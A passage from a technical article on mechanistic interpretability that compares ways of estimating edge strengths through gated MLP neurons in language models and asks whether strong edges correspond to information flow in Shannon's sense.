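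The second-order term recovers most of the effect when the branches cancel and more than half of it for the silent neuron, but it makes the closed-gate estimate worse. At g = −6, SiLU slopes and bends slightly downwards, and the correction extends that bend over a step of 8. The first two derivatives at −6 don't capture the gate's opening near zero.

Integrating gradients along the path solves this problem. The researcher moves the activation in stages from its old value to its new one, computes the gradient at each stage, and multiplies the average gradient by δ. As the number of stages grows, the result approaches the exact finite effect. The table uses five gradients, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the step. If the response is smooth, a single gradient halfway may be enough. This gives 0.506 in the running example, but −2.18 for the closed gate, which is still closed halfway through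 the step.

In language models, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that estimates from midpoint gradients come close to the effect of patching a whole state. When a set of prompts is mirrored, so that each pair appears in both orders, the error of the usual starting-point gradients is about −2 times the error of the midpoint ones. This happens because using both orders amounts to averaging the gradients at the two ends of the step. In the running example, that average is 0.489, which is 0.011 too low, while the midpoint estimate is 0.006 too high.

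Neither correction can reveal two sources that work only together, because the finite effect of each source alone is already zero.

### How well the corrections work in language models

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the second-order correction on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used a second backward pass to compute the product of H with δ without building H. For large changes, they split the step into K parts and corrected each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

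The table shows some of their results. Each error is an average over the five components with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, two people go somewhere, one of them then gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. In the fact task, the model completes a factual statement, and the second prompt has a random token in one position. All the models except Pythia have gated MLPs.

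| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

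On the name task, five steps removed about 80 per cent of the error in the Qwen and Llama models and about 60 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. On the fact task, they removed less than a quarter of it in every gated model. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so an error of 41 per cent after ten steps is surprisingly large. Either the response bends too sharply for ten steps to capture, or something other than curvature contributes to the error. In Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error, much as it did for the closed gate, and splitting the step undid the increase.

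Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the rest of the network. The curvature of the model's answer was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's curvature alone gave errors above 750 per cent. The single-neuron formula above therefore cannot replace the full calculation when the target is the model's answer.

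These results offer little direct evidence about gated neurons. In gated models, Zhang and Wang tested attention heads and, for Qwen, the outputs of whole MLP layers. They tested individual neurons only in models with ordinary GELU layers. There, the correction cut the error by 56 to 67 per cent when they patched a neuron's input and by 2 to 7 per cent when they patched its activation. Corrections may therefore add little for edges that start from a neuron's activation.

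They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. It is 0.17 in the running example and 3.2 for the closed gate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components were that far off. The score is high for the closed gate, where the correction fails, so a high score is a reason to measure the effect directly rather than trust the corrected estimate.

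Attribution patching covers every component with one backward pass, but each corrected component needs its own Hessian product, which takes one forward and two backward passes. Patching a component directly takes a single forward pass, so for a short list of components, a researcher may as well measure the true effects. The corrections still take much less compute than integrated gradients, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more, against 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction.

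Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, build on that option. They studied individual MLP neurons in three gated models and ran about 256 exact patches per layer on each prompt. They used some of these patches on a pilot sample drawn evenly from neurons with small, medium and large estimates, and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. Their method replaces the estimates for the patched neurons with the exact measurements and adds the pilot sample's median error to all the other estimates.

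A single shift helps because the errors of many neurons on one prompt have the same sign. The method lowered the average error, compared with using the same running time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates, by 17 to 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, 11 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B. It took one to two seconds per layer in Gemma. The pilot has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

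Shifting the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the same amount preserves their signed order, so the method improves the sizes of the estimates more than their ranking. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

Zhang and colleagues also tried learning a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent for two Qwen models on factual prompts, but increased it by 52 per cent for one of them on the name task. A learned correction therefore needs checking on held-out prompts from the same task.

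### Dividing an activation among its inputs

Credit rules start from an activation and ask how much of it each input supplied. The simplest rule multiplies each input by its derivative. For the running neuron, the total over all inputs is

φ′(g)·u·g + φ(g)·u = 1.86 + 1.46 = 3.32

although the activation is only 1.46. The activation is a product, and the rule gives each branch credit for at least the whole of it.

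Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, avoid this double counting. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the procedure of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Three of its rules apply to a gated MLP:

- Treat the root mean square in the normalisation as a constant.
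- Write SiLU(g) as g·sigmoid(g) and treat the sigmoid as a constant, so that φ(g)/g replaces the slope φ′(g). This is the identity rule.
- Halve the contributions of both branches to the product. This is the half rule.

Together, the identity and half rules replace the neuron's gradient with

½·[(φ(g)/g)·u·w_g + φ(g)·w_u]

Each branch now receives half of 1.46, and the total matches the activation. But for the edge in the running example, the result is ½(0.731 − 0.292) = 0.219, which is less than half the true change of 0.500 and further from it than the derivative is.

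The half rule is exact when the neuron's entire input is removed. Removal sets both readings to zero and lowers the activation by 1.46, as the half rule predicts, whereas the derivative predicts a fall of 3.32. Replacing an activation with its value from another prompt is usually a change between a small step and complete removal, so neither rule is always better for patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs from the name task. The table shows the correlations for their three gated models and, for comparison, GPT-2 Large.

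| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |

RelP did better in every row and needs no more computation than attribution patching. But the largest gain is in GPT-2 Large, which has no gates, so much of the benefit must come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. Correlation also ignores overall scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1. These results support using the whole set of rules to locate important components, but they provide little evidence about whether the half rule gives the right size for an edge between neurons.

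In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the feature circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues also used relevance patching to find neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. Those circuits are stronger evidence that the rules help in gated models.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, weight the two branches separately. (ICML lists the method as *Dual Path Attribution*.) They start from the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the target token and carry it backwards through the model in a single pass. In the MLP, their coefficient for a neuron is

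μ_gate·(φ(g)/g)·u·w_g + μ_up·φ(g)·w_u

with μ_gate + μ_up = 1. The default weights of 0.5 give the half rule. Any other weights that add up to 1 also restore the total of 1.46, because under the identity rule each branch accounts for the whole activation. Yet the edge in the running example ranges from −0.292, with all the weight on the value branch, to 0.731, with all of it on the gate. Getting the total right does not determine how to divide it.

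Jantsch and colleagues also found no single division of the weight that worked best in their experiments. On factual prompts, scores for input tokens were most accurate with 50 to 70 per cent of the weight on paths that carry content, such as the value branch, while scores for heads and neurons were most accurate with about 20 per cent. They chose equal weights as a compromise. In the running example, a gate weight of 0.8 gives 0.526, which is close to the true change only by coincidence. If the source raised the value reading by 0.4 instead of lowering it, the same weights would give 0.643, but the true change would be 1.48.

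To test the rankings, Jantsch and colleagues removed the highest-ranked heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which should destroy the correct prediction, and then kept only those components, which should preserve it. On factual prompts, the method's combined score was 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching. On the name task, the method scored 86.9 and attribution patching scored 84.4, but ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9.

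Jantsch and colleagues also compared the method's scores for all 1,024 attention heads with exact patching on the name task and found a correlation of 0.80. This supports the method for heads but doesn't test how it splits credit inside the MLP. The method's main advantage is speed on long texts. On a reading-comprehension dataset, it took 129 seconds, compared with about 5,370 for exact patching. They warn that accuracy may fall where components interact strongly, because the method discards second-order terms.

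### Freezing the gate

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, attributes the MLP's output entirely to the value branch. His "detached Jacobian" treats the output of φ, the attention weights and the normalisation as constants. The rest of the model is then linear, and multiplying the input embeddings by this Jacobian reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden tested Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other model families, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

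The match holds only at the input where Golden computed the Jacobian. With the gate frozen, the activation of the neuron in the running example is 0.731·u, which gives the correct 1.46 at u = 2. After a unit step along the source, the frozen rule predicts that the activation falls to 1.17. It actually rises to 1.96, because the source opens the gate, which the frozen rule holds fixed.

The algebra guarantees that the detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one input, whatever the model's weights, so the match is no evidence that the Jacobian describes how the model would respond to a change. The detached Jacobian is useful for seeing how content reaches the output when the gates and attention patterns are held fixed. On the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", its strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to words such as "most", which was the model's prediction, and "one".

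Researchers can also intervene on the model by freezing a branch during a run. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports using this method to study the loss of an internal signal for whether a statement is true. Freezing the value branch at its average recovered two to eight times as much of the signal as freezing the gate, though the result was clearly outside sampling noise only in Llama-3.2-3B. Freezing the gate before φ instead of after it reversed the sign of the result, because φ of an average is not the average of φ. Researchers should therefore state whether they froze the gate before or after φ.

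Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, apply a similar idea to ungated models. They hold the outputs of the activation functions and the attention weights fixed, then trace a prediction back through the components that contributed to it. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, their edge scores predicted the damage from removing a component's influence on later layers, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers.

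The credit Chen and colleagues assigned did not always match causal importance. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even when the researchers removed the task from the text. Credit for the components known to perform the task fell sharply on those control prompts. Extending the method to gated layers would require a further choice, because credit can pass back through either branch of a gated MLP but only through the input to the activation function in an ungated one.

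### Replacing the layer with learned features

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs without dividing the gated product, by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The method then freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation, and adds error terms so that the replacement gives the same output as the model on the chosen prompt.

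With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another's input is linear. The edge between them is the source feature's activation times a weight, so an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 give an edge of 1.2. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. The gate no longer appears in the calculation, but the edges describe the transcoder, which may compute the same outputs in a different way from the original MLP.

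To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model and compared the changes in other features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore best suited to suggesting hypotheses about a particular prompt, which is how Ameisen and colleagues use them. The graphs also leave out any influence that works by changing where the model attends.

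Shabalin and Piotrowski built the same kind of graph from the most active neurons, using the relevance-patching rules in place of a transcoder. In Gemma 3 27B, they found neurons related to distress and apology. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons alone matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. But some transcoders accounted for more of the computation when the graph had only 10 to 100 active units per token.

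### One edge under each rule

The table compares the rules for the neuron in the running example. The second column gives the estimated effect of a unit step along the source, and the third gives the estimated fall in activation from removing the neuron's whole input.

| Rule | Unit step | Whole input removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0.635 | 3.32 |
| Derivative with second-order term | 0.525 | 1.16 |
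| Half rule | 0.219 | 1.46 |
| Frozen gate | −0.292 | 1.46 |
| True change | 0.500 | 1.46 |

<br>

The exact derivative gives the rate of response to a very small change, and the second-order term extends it to a change of stated size. The half rule and its weighted versions divide up the activation present on one prompt. Freezing the gate isolates the source's effect through the value branch. That effect is negative here because the source lowers the value reading, even though the neuron's activation rises. The table has no row for attribution graphs because the neuron is not one of their units.

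### Layers that suit linear rules

Some researchers change the layer so that simple rules fit it better. A bilinear MLP drops φ and multiplies the two readings directly, so that a = g·u. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, report that such layers perform competitively. The layer's output along any direction r is then

r·MLP(x) = xᵀBx

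where B is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights and r. If the normalised input changes by δ, the output along r changes by exactly 2xᵀBδ + δᵀBδ. One second-order correction is therefore exact for a step of any size, as long as the normalisation stays fixed. Without φ, the running neuron has a derivative of 0.6 and a second-order term of −0.2, and the true change is 0.4. Gradient times input is always exactly twice the output, so halving it restores the total without an identity rule.

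Pearce and colleagues split B into its eigenvectors, input directions that each contribute separately to the output. They found interpretable structure with few important directions in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that weight decay and training with noise made these directions easier to interpret.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, keeps a gate but uses it to select a few neurons from a very large pool. The selected neurons are linear, and the layer takes a gate-weighted sum of their outputs. In language models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design improved perplexity over standard layers, including SwiGLU, for the same training compute. Adding SiLU to the neurons of a 1.2-billion-parameter model worsened its perplexity from 18.2 to 20.6.

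Once the gating weights are fixed, the layer is linear, so the frozen-gate rule describes exactly how it transforms the input. But freezing the weights ignores their own dependence on the input, and the output can jump when a change in the input makes the gate select different neurons. Both designs require training a model with the new layers, so neither helps with an existing SwiGLU model.

### Choosing a method

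The choice depends mainly on whether the question concerns a change or the division of an existing activation.

- **A direct edge into a gated neuron.** Calculate the finite effect from the new readings. Use the derivative to search a large number of pairs.
- **Effects through several layers.** Rank the components with attribution patching or RelP, then patch the top of the list and a random sample. If there are thousands of neurons, the errors in the random sample can also correct the estimates for the rest.
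- **A source that may open closed gates.** Patch it directly, or average gradients along the path if patching is impractical. A single second-order correction can make the estimate worse.
- **The contributions to one activation or logit.** Use the half rule, and repeat the calculation with more weight on each branch. If an edge changes sign, the data do not support a claim about its direction.
- **The route that content takes through the model.** Freeze the gates and attention patterns, and state that the result excludes any influence on them.
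- **Relations between concepts.** Use an attribution graph to find candidate links, then test the important ones in the original model.

Edges should be specified together with the rule used to compute them, because strengths from different rules are not comparable. In the running example, the squared edge is 0.40 with the exact derivative, 0.09 with the frozen gate and 0.05 with the half rule, while the squared true change is 0.25.

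## Whether a strong edge means that information flows

Researchers often describe a strong edge as a flow of information. The phrase has at least three meanings:

- **Influence.** Changing the source changes the target. Derivatives and finite effects both measure this.
- **Attribution to an output.** Part of the model's answer depends on a component or a path. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), for example, presents a method that removes the effect of whole paths from input to output, with the aim of tracing "information flow" more precisely. The credit rules of the previous section also belong here.
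- **Information in Shannon's sense.** Knowing the source reduces uncertainty about the target by some number of bits.

Edge strength and information flow can differ even for a single edge. Suppose a source has the same activation on every prompt. Changing that activation may still change the target a great deal, and a credit rule may assign the source much of the target's activation. But the source carries zero bits, because its activation never varies.

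The term "information flow" is similarly ambiguous in neuroscience. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, note that it can mean information about a particular thing, such as the picture an animal is looking at, or simply that one brain area drives another. *A Path Already Walked* describes its measure as infinitesimal sensitivity, which is a kind of influence, and makes no claim about Shannon information. Influence and Shannon information are related only under strict conditions.

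### Mutual information in a network without noise

The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if X and Y are independent. If Y is a copy of a fair coin toss X, it is 1 bit, and if the copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it is 0.53 bits. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), is the information that X and Y share once Z is known. Both are symmetric in X and Y, so neither gives a direction of influence.

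Mutual information does not depend on the scale of the variables, so it avoids the earlier problem of arbitrary neuron scales. However, it is nearly useless in a network without randomness.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite. If the inputs are discrete, it equals the entropy of the input for almost any choice of weights, at least with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. This happens because the layer's values are assumed to have unlimited precision. If y = 0.001x, someone who can read every digit of y can recover x exactly, as they could if y = 1000x. Both links carry infinite information, although their squared derivatives differ by a factor of a trillion.

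Language models are an example of the discrete case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that different prompts lead to different hidden states. The proof requires some conditions, all of which hold for GPT-2 according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). If a hidden state identifies the prompt, and there are 4,096 equally likely prompts, then the state contains 12 bits about the prompt, regardless of its depth or what the model has computed by then.

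Real activations have limited precision (a bfloat16 number can hold at most 16 bits), so the information they carry is finite but depends on the number format. Earlier studies of small networks grouped activations into bins and found that the estimated information changed during training. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated such an estimate for 4,096 inputs and showed that it approached a constant 12 bits as the bins shrank. The changes seen with wide bins reflected how closely the network clustered its inputs, which is a different quantity from the information.

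They added Gaussian (normally distributed) noise to every hidden neuron, which blurs the last digits and makes the information finite. Small amounts of noise did little harm to the image classifiers trained this way. The average number of validation errors was 50 with no noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. A pretrained language model has no such noise, so researchers who want to measure bits have to add some, and the measured value depends on how much they add.

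### When the squared derivative measures information

With noise, there is one setting in which the squared derivative does measure information. Suppose a researcher adds a small random signal x to the source and reads the resulting change y in the target through some noise n:

y = Jx + n

Let the coordinates of n and x be independent normal variables, with variance 1 for n and variance s for x. Then s is the signal-to-noise ratio.

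The information is the uncertainty about y before x is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A normal vector with covariance matrix C has entropy ½ log₂ det(2πe·C). Before x is known, C is s·JJᵀ + I. Afterwards, only the noise is left and C is I. Subtracting gives

I(x;y) = ½ log₂ det(I + s·JJᵀ) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s·σᵢ²)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of J. Each principal direction of J acts as a separate channel, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains for the same type of system. For small z, ln(1 + z) is close to z. If all the s·σᵢ² are small, then

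I(x;y) ≈ s·‖J‖² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72·s·‖J‖² bits

because the squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm. For the edge in the running example, with a squared derivative of 0.40, a signal with s = 0.01 carries about 0.003 bits.

The same reasoning is standard in research on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the actions as a small perturbation, keeps only the linear response, assumes a Gaussian signal and adds observation noise. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) uses the corresponding log-determinant for linearised dynamics.

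The approximation fails as the signal gets stronger. The table compares two Jacobians with the same squared norm of 9. In the first, two target neurons have parallel gradients, so all the strength lies in one direction and the squared singular values are 9 and 0. In the second, the gradients have the same length but are orthogonal, so the squared singular values are both 4.5.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Bits with (9, 0) | Bits with (4.5, 4.5) | Bits predicted from the norm |
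|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 2.46 | 6.49 |
| 100 | 4.91 | 8.82 | 649 |

At s = 0.01, the norm predicts both values to within about 5 per cent. At s = 1, its prediction is far too high for both, and the second Jacobian carries almost 50 per cent more information than the first. Once a channel is strong, doubling its squared singular value adds only half a bit. A second direction therefore adds more information than strengthening the first, but the norm does not distinguish between these two changes.

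The derivation makes five assumptions:

- **The response is linear over the range of the signal.** The perturbation tests described earlier can check this.
- **The signal is normal, with the same variance in every source coordinate and no correlation between them.** The normal shape matters least. According to *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, features of the signal's distribution beyond its mean and variance do not affect the information in a single channel up to third order in s. The equal variances matter more, as the next paragraph shows.
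- **The noise is normal, independent of the signal, and equally strong in every target coordinate.** Its size sets the scale of the result. If a neuron's activation becomes 10 times larger and the noise stays the same, the information in a weak signal becomes 100 times larger. Making the noise a fixed fraction of each target's standard deviation removes this dependence.
- **The signal is weak compared with the noise, in every direction and on every prompt.** A small perturbation is not enough, because s can still be large if the noise is even smaller.
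- **Whoever reads the target knows the prompt.** J changes with the text, so averaging over prompts gives the information available to someone who knows J each time.

Suppose the signal's total variance is 0.02, as it is for the two coordinates at s = 0.01, but the sender can divide it between directions in any proportion. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives the optimal division, called water-filling, which puts all of a weak signal into the strongest direction. The first Jacobian can then carry 0.119 bits, while the second still carries 0.064. A link's channel capacity, the most information it could carry, is therefore not proportional to the Frobenius norm, even for weak signals.

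Rare large derivatives can break the fourth assumption. An edge with a derivative of 10 on one prompt in 100 and 0 on the rest has the same average squared derivative as an edge with a derivative of 1 on every prompt. With s = 1, however, the first edge carries an average of 0.03 bits and the second carries 0.5 bits.

### An edge that correlation misses

The fifth assumption matters for gated neurons, and the reason is easiest to see without φ. Suppose a neuron computes a = g·u, where g and u are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

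| g | u | a | ∂a/∂g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

When a is 1, g is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the same is true when a is −1, so the activation alone shares no information with g. It also shares none with u. Once u is known, however, the activation determines g completely, so I(g;a|u) is 1 bit. The correlation between g and a is 0 and so is the average derivative, but the average squared derivative is 1.

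A map based on correlations would leave this edge out, while a map based on squared derivatives includes it at full strength. The neuron is a version of the exclusive-or function, information theory's standard example of synergy, which is information that two variables carry only in combination. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use exclusive-or to reject two common measures of causal strength. The average causal effect of changing one input is zero, and an analysis of variance finds no influence because knowing one input does not make the output more predictable.

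The other measures change with how the readings vary, while the squared derivative stays the same:

| Readings | Correlation of g and a | I(g;a) | I(g;a given u) | Average squared derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and balanced | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 |
| Independent, u = 1 in 90% of cases | 0.8 | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 1 |
| u always equal to g | undefined | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

In the last row, the neuron always outputs 1, so an observer would learn nothing from it, even though reversing g alone would reverse the output. Gated neurons whose two branches detect the same concept may come close to this case.

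The zero in the first row depends on leaving out SiLU. With SiLU restored, the activation is 0.73 or −0.73 when g = 1, and −0.27 or 0.27 when g = −1. All four values are different, so the activation determines both g and u exactly, even though its correlation with g is still zero. Noise larger than the gaps between these values would hide most of this information.

Correlation can also indicate an edge where there is none, as with the neurons in one layer that have nearly identical weights. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) uses a similar case to distinguish shared information from flow. Two units that each copy a third unit share 1 bit, but the flow between them is 0. The same caution applies to functional connectivity between attention heads.

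### Copies of the same signal

Summing edges can overstate how much a layer transmits. Suppose a source is +1 or −1 with equal probability and two neurons copy it exactly. Each edge has a squared derivative of 1, so the total is 2, but the two neurons together transmit only one bit to later layers, the same as either would alone. With ten copies, the total would be 10 and the neurons would still transmit one bit.

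A second copy of a Gaussian signal adds no information if the noise enters before the signal splits, but if each copy has its own independent noise, later layers can average the copies to recover more information. In that case, two neurons that each have a derivative of 1 with respect to the same source together carry ½ log₂(1 + 2s) bits about it, where s is the signal-to-noise ratio of each copy. The second copy raises the information from 0.50 to 0.79 bits at s = 1 and nearly doubles it, from 0.0072 to 0.0143 bits, at s = 0.01.

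In the weak-signal setting where the squared Frobenius norm measures information, two copies of the same signal count almost double because the derivation gives each target its own noise. A transformer has no noise of its own that could determine whether independent or shared noise is the right assumption. A researcher who wants to treat exact copies as one signal has to model them with shared noise, and the squared Frobenius norm then no longer measures the information.

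*Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) accounts for overlap by writing a layer's "effective information" as sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity is the information the connections would contribute if they did not overlap, and degeneracy is the part lost to overlap. In many training runs, particularly in hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy later. If both rise by the same amount, the connections get stronger without transmitting more information.

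Redundancy can also make edges look too weak. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a receiver takes a majority vote over several copies of one bit. With three copies, corrupting any one link leaves the outcome unchanged. Each link therefore has zero strength when tested alone, although the three together transmit 1 bit.

### Causal definitions of information flow

Several definitions combine Shannon's measure with interventions. Ay and Polani start from how hydrologists trace water, by adding dye and looking for it downstream. The analogue for a network would be to inject noise at one point and measure the information about it elsewhere, much as in the Gaussian derivation. Ay and Polani warn that this would not measure information flows directly, because they do not add up as flows of matter do. Additivity is what lets a tiny perturbation measure the undisturbed flow of matter.

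Their own definition replaces observation with intervention. To measure the flow from A to B, they set a group of other units S to some values, set A to each of its possible values, and record the distribution of B:

I(A→B | Ŝ) = Σ p(s)·p(a|ŝ)·p(b|â,ŝ) · log₂[ p(b|â,ŝ) / p(b|ŝ) ]

A hat marks a value set by intervention, and p(b|ŝ) is the average of p(b|â,ŝ) over the values of A. If S contains all of B's other direct inputs, the result is the direct flow from A to B. For the product neuron with independent readings, the flow from g to a is 0 bits when S is empty and 1 bit when S contains u.

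Ay and Polani define the measure for units with finitely many states, so applying it to a transformer requires binning values or adding noise. The measure also depends on combinations of values that may never occur. In one of their examples, X and Y are always equal and Z copies X, and the flow from X to Z, with Y set by intervention, is 1 bit. If Z instead picks a random value whenever X and Y differ, the flow falls to 0.31 bits, although only an intervention could reveal the change. The derivative avoids such combinations because it involves no large change.

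Janzing and colleagues intervene on the connection instead of the unit. They cut the link from X to Y and feed Y an independent draw from X's usual distribution. The strength of the link is the relative entropy between the original and the new joint distribution, which measures in bits how different the two are. By this measure, the link has a strength of 1 bit in all three rows of the table for the product neuron, including the last, where the output never varies.

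The cut is practical to simulate in a transformer, by shuffling a source's values among the prompts and giving the shuffled values only to the chosen target. This is close to path patching with resampled activations, except that it compares whole distributions instead of average effects. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of a continuous link is infinite without noise, and in their simulations estimates became inaccurate when the noise was very small.

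They also work out the linear case. If Y depends linearly on independent inputs plus Gaussian noise, the strength of a link with coefficient α is

½ log₂(1 + s·α²)

where s is the source's variance divided by the noise variance. This is the Gaussian-channel formula for a single source and target. When the source varies independently of the target's other inputs, their measure equals I(X;Y|Z), with Z the other inputs, and so does Ay and Polani's direct flow.

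The averaged squared derivative approximates these definitions. It is proportional to the direct causal flow of a weak, artificial signal when the rest of the target's input is known. To approximate the flow from the source's natural variation, a researcher has to multiply the squared derivative by the source's variance and assume that the response is linear over the range of that variation and that the noise is still large in comparison.

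Transfer entropy instead measures prediction, as the information that a source adds about a target's next state beyond what the target's own past provides. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) compared it with Ay and Polani's flow in a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, most of the row repeats a regular background pattern, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it.

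In the background, causal flow was strong but transfer entropy was almost zero. Changing a cell would have changed its neighbour, but the neighbour's own past already predicted its next state. Transfer entropy was high only at the gliders, where causal flow was no higher than elsewhere. The average causal flow was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy that also took the other neighbour into account was 0.193 bits with a 16-step history and 0.521 bits with a one-step history, which includes only the direct causes.

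Lizier and Prokopenko recommend finding the causal links first and then measuring information transfer along them. The squared derivative is suited to the first step. It can be large where a target's behaviour is completely predictable, just as causal flow can be in the background pattern, so a strong edge does not identify where a model takes in new information.

### What the information is about

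None of these measures includes what the information is about, but Venkatesh and colleagues make it part of their definition. They choose a message M, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and ask which edges carry information about it. A simple test is whether an edge's value depends statistically on M, but this fails for a version of the product neuron. One edge carries the exclusive-or of M and a random bit Z, and another carries Z. Neither value alone depends statistically on M, but the receiver can recover M from the two together. The test would therefore show M disappearing from the network and then reappearing.

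They therefore count an edge as carrying information about M if its value depends on M given the values of some (possibly empty) set of other edges. Under this definition, an unbroken path of such edges always leads from the input to any unit whose output depends on M. Oddly, the edge carrying Z also counts, although Z was never computed from M. The definition also determines only whether an edge carries information about M, not how much.

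Applying it to a language model would be difficult. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, each neuron has 2¹⁴³³⁵ possible sets of other neurons to condition on. The larger problem is probably that almost every edge would pass the simplest test. Without noise, changing the subject's number usually changes almost every later activation at least slightly. A researcher would need to add noise or require a minimum amount of information.

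The variation between prompts can supply that noise. Suppose changing the subject from singular to plural moves the source by one unit and raises the neuron's activation by 0.50, as in the running example, and that both forms are equally common. If everything else in the prompts makes the activation vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the activation predicts the subject's number almost perfectly and carries nearly 1 bit about it. If that standard deviation is 5, the activation carries about 0.002 bits, even though the edge can be the same.

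Defining the source as the average plural-minus-singular difference, as in the earlier specification, connects the edge to the message, but not exclusively, because other properties of the text may move the stream in the same direction. An edge also does not distinguish a neuron that computes something from one that passes on what it received. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) raises this point about the link strength of Janzing and colleagues, which was never meant to measure a unit's own contribution.

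### Whether later layers use it

A target can also receive information that has no further effect. Venkatesh and colleagues give an example of a unit that receives part of a message but does not use it, and they remark that "utilization" is hard to express mathematically without interventions. The same happens when a gated neuron writes in a direction that later layers do not use. We cannot detect this from the length of the neuron's write vector.

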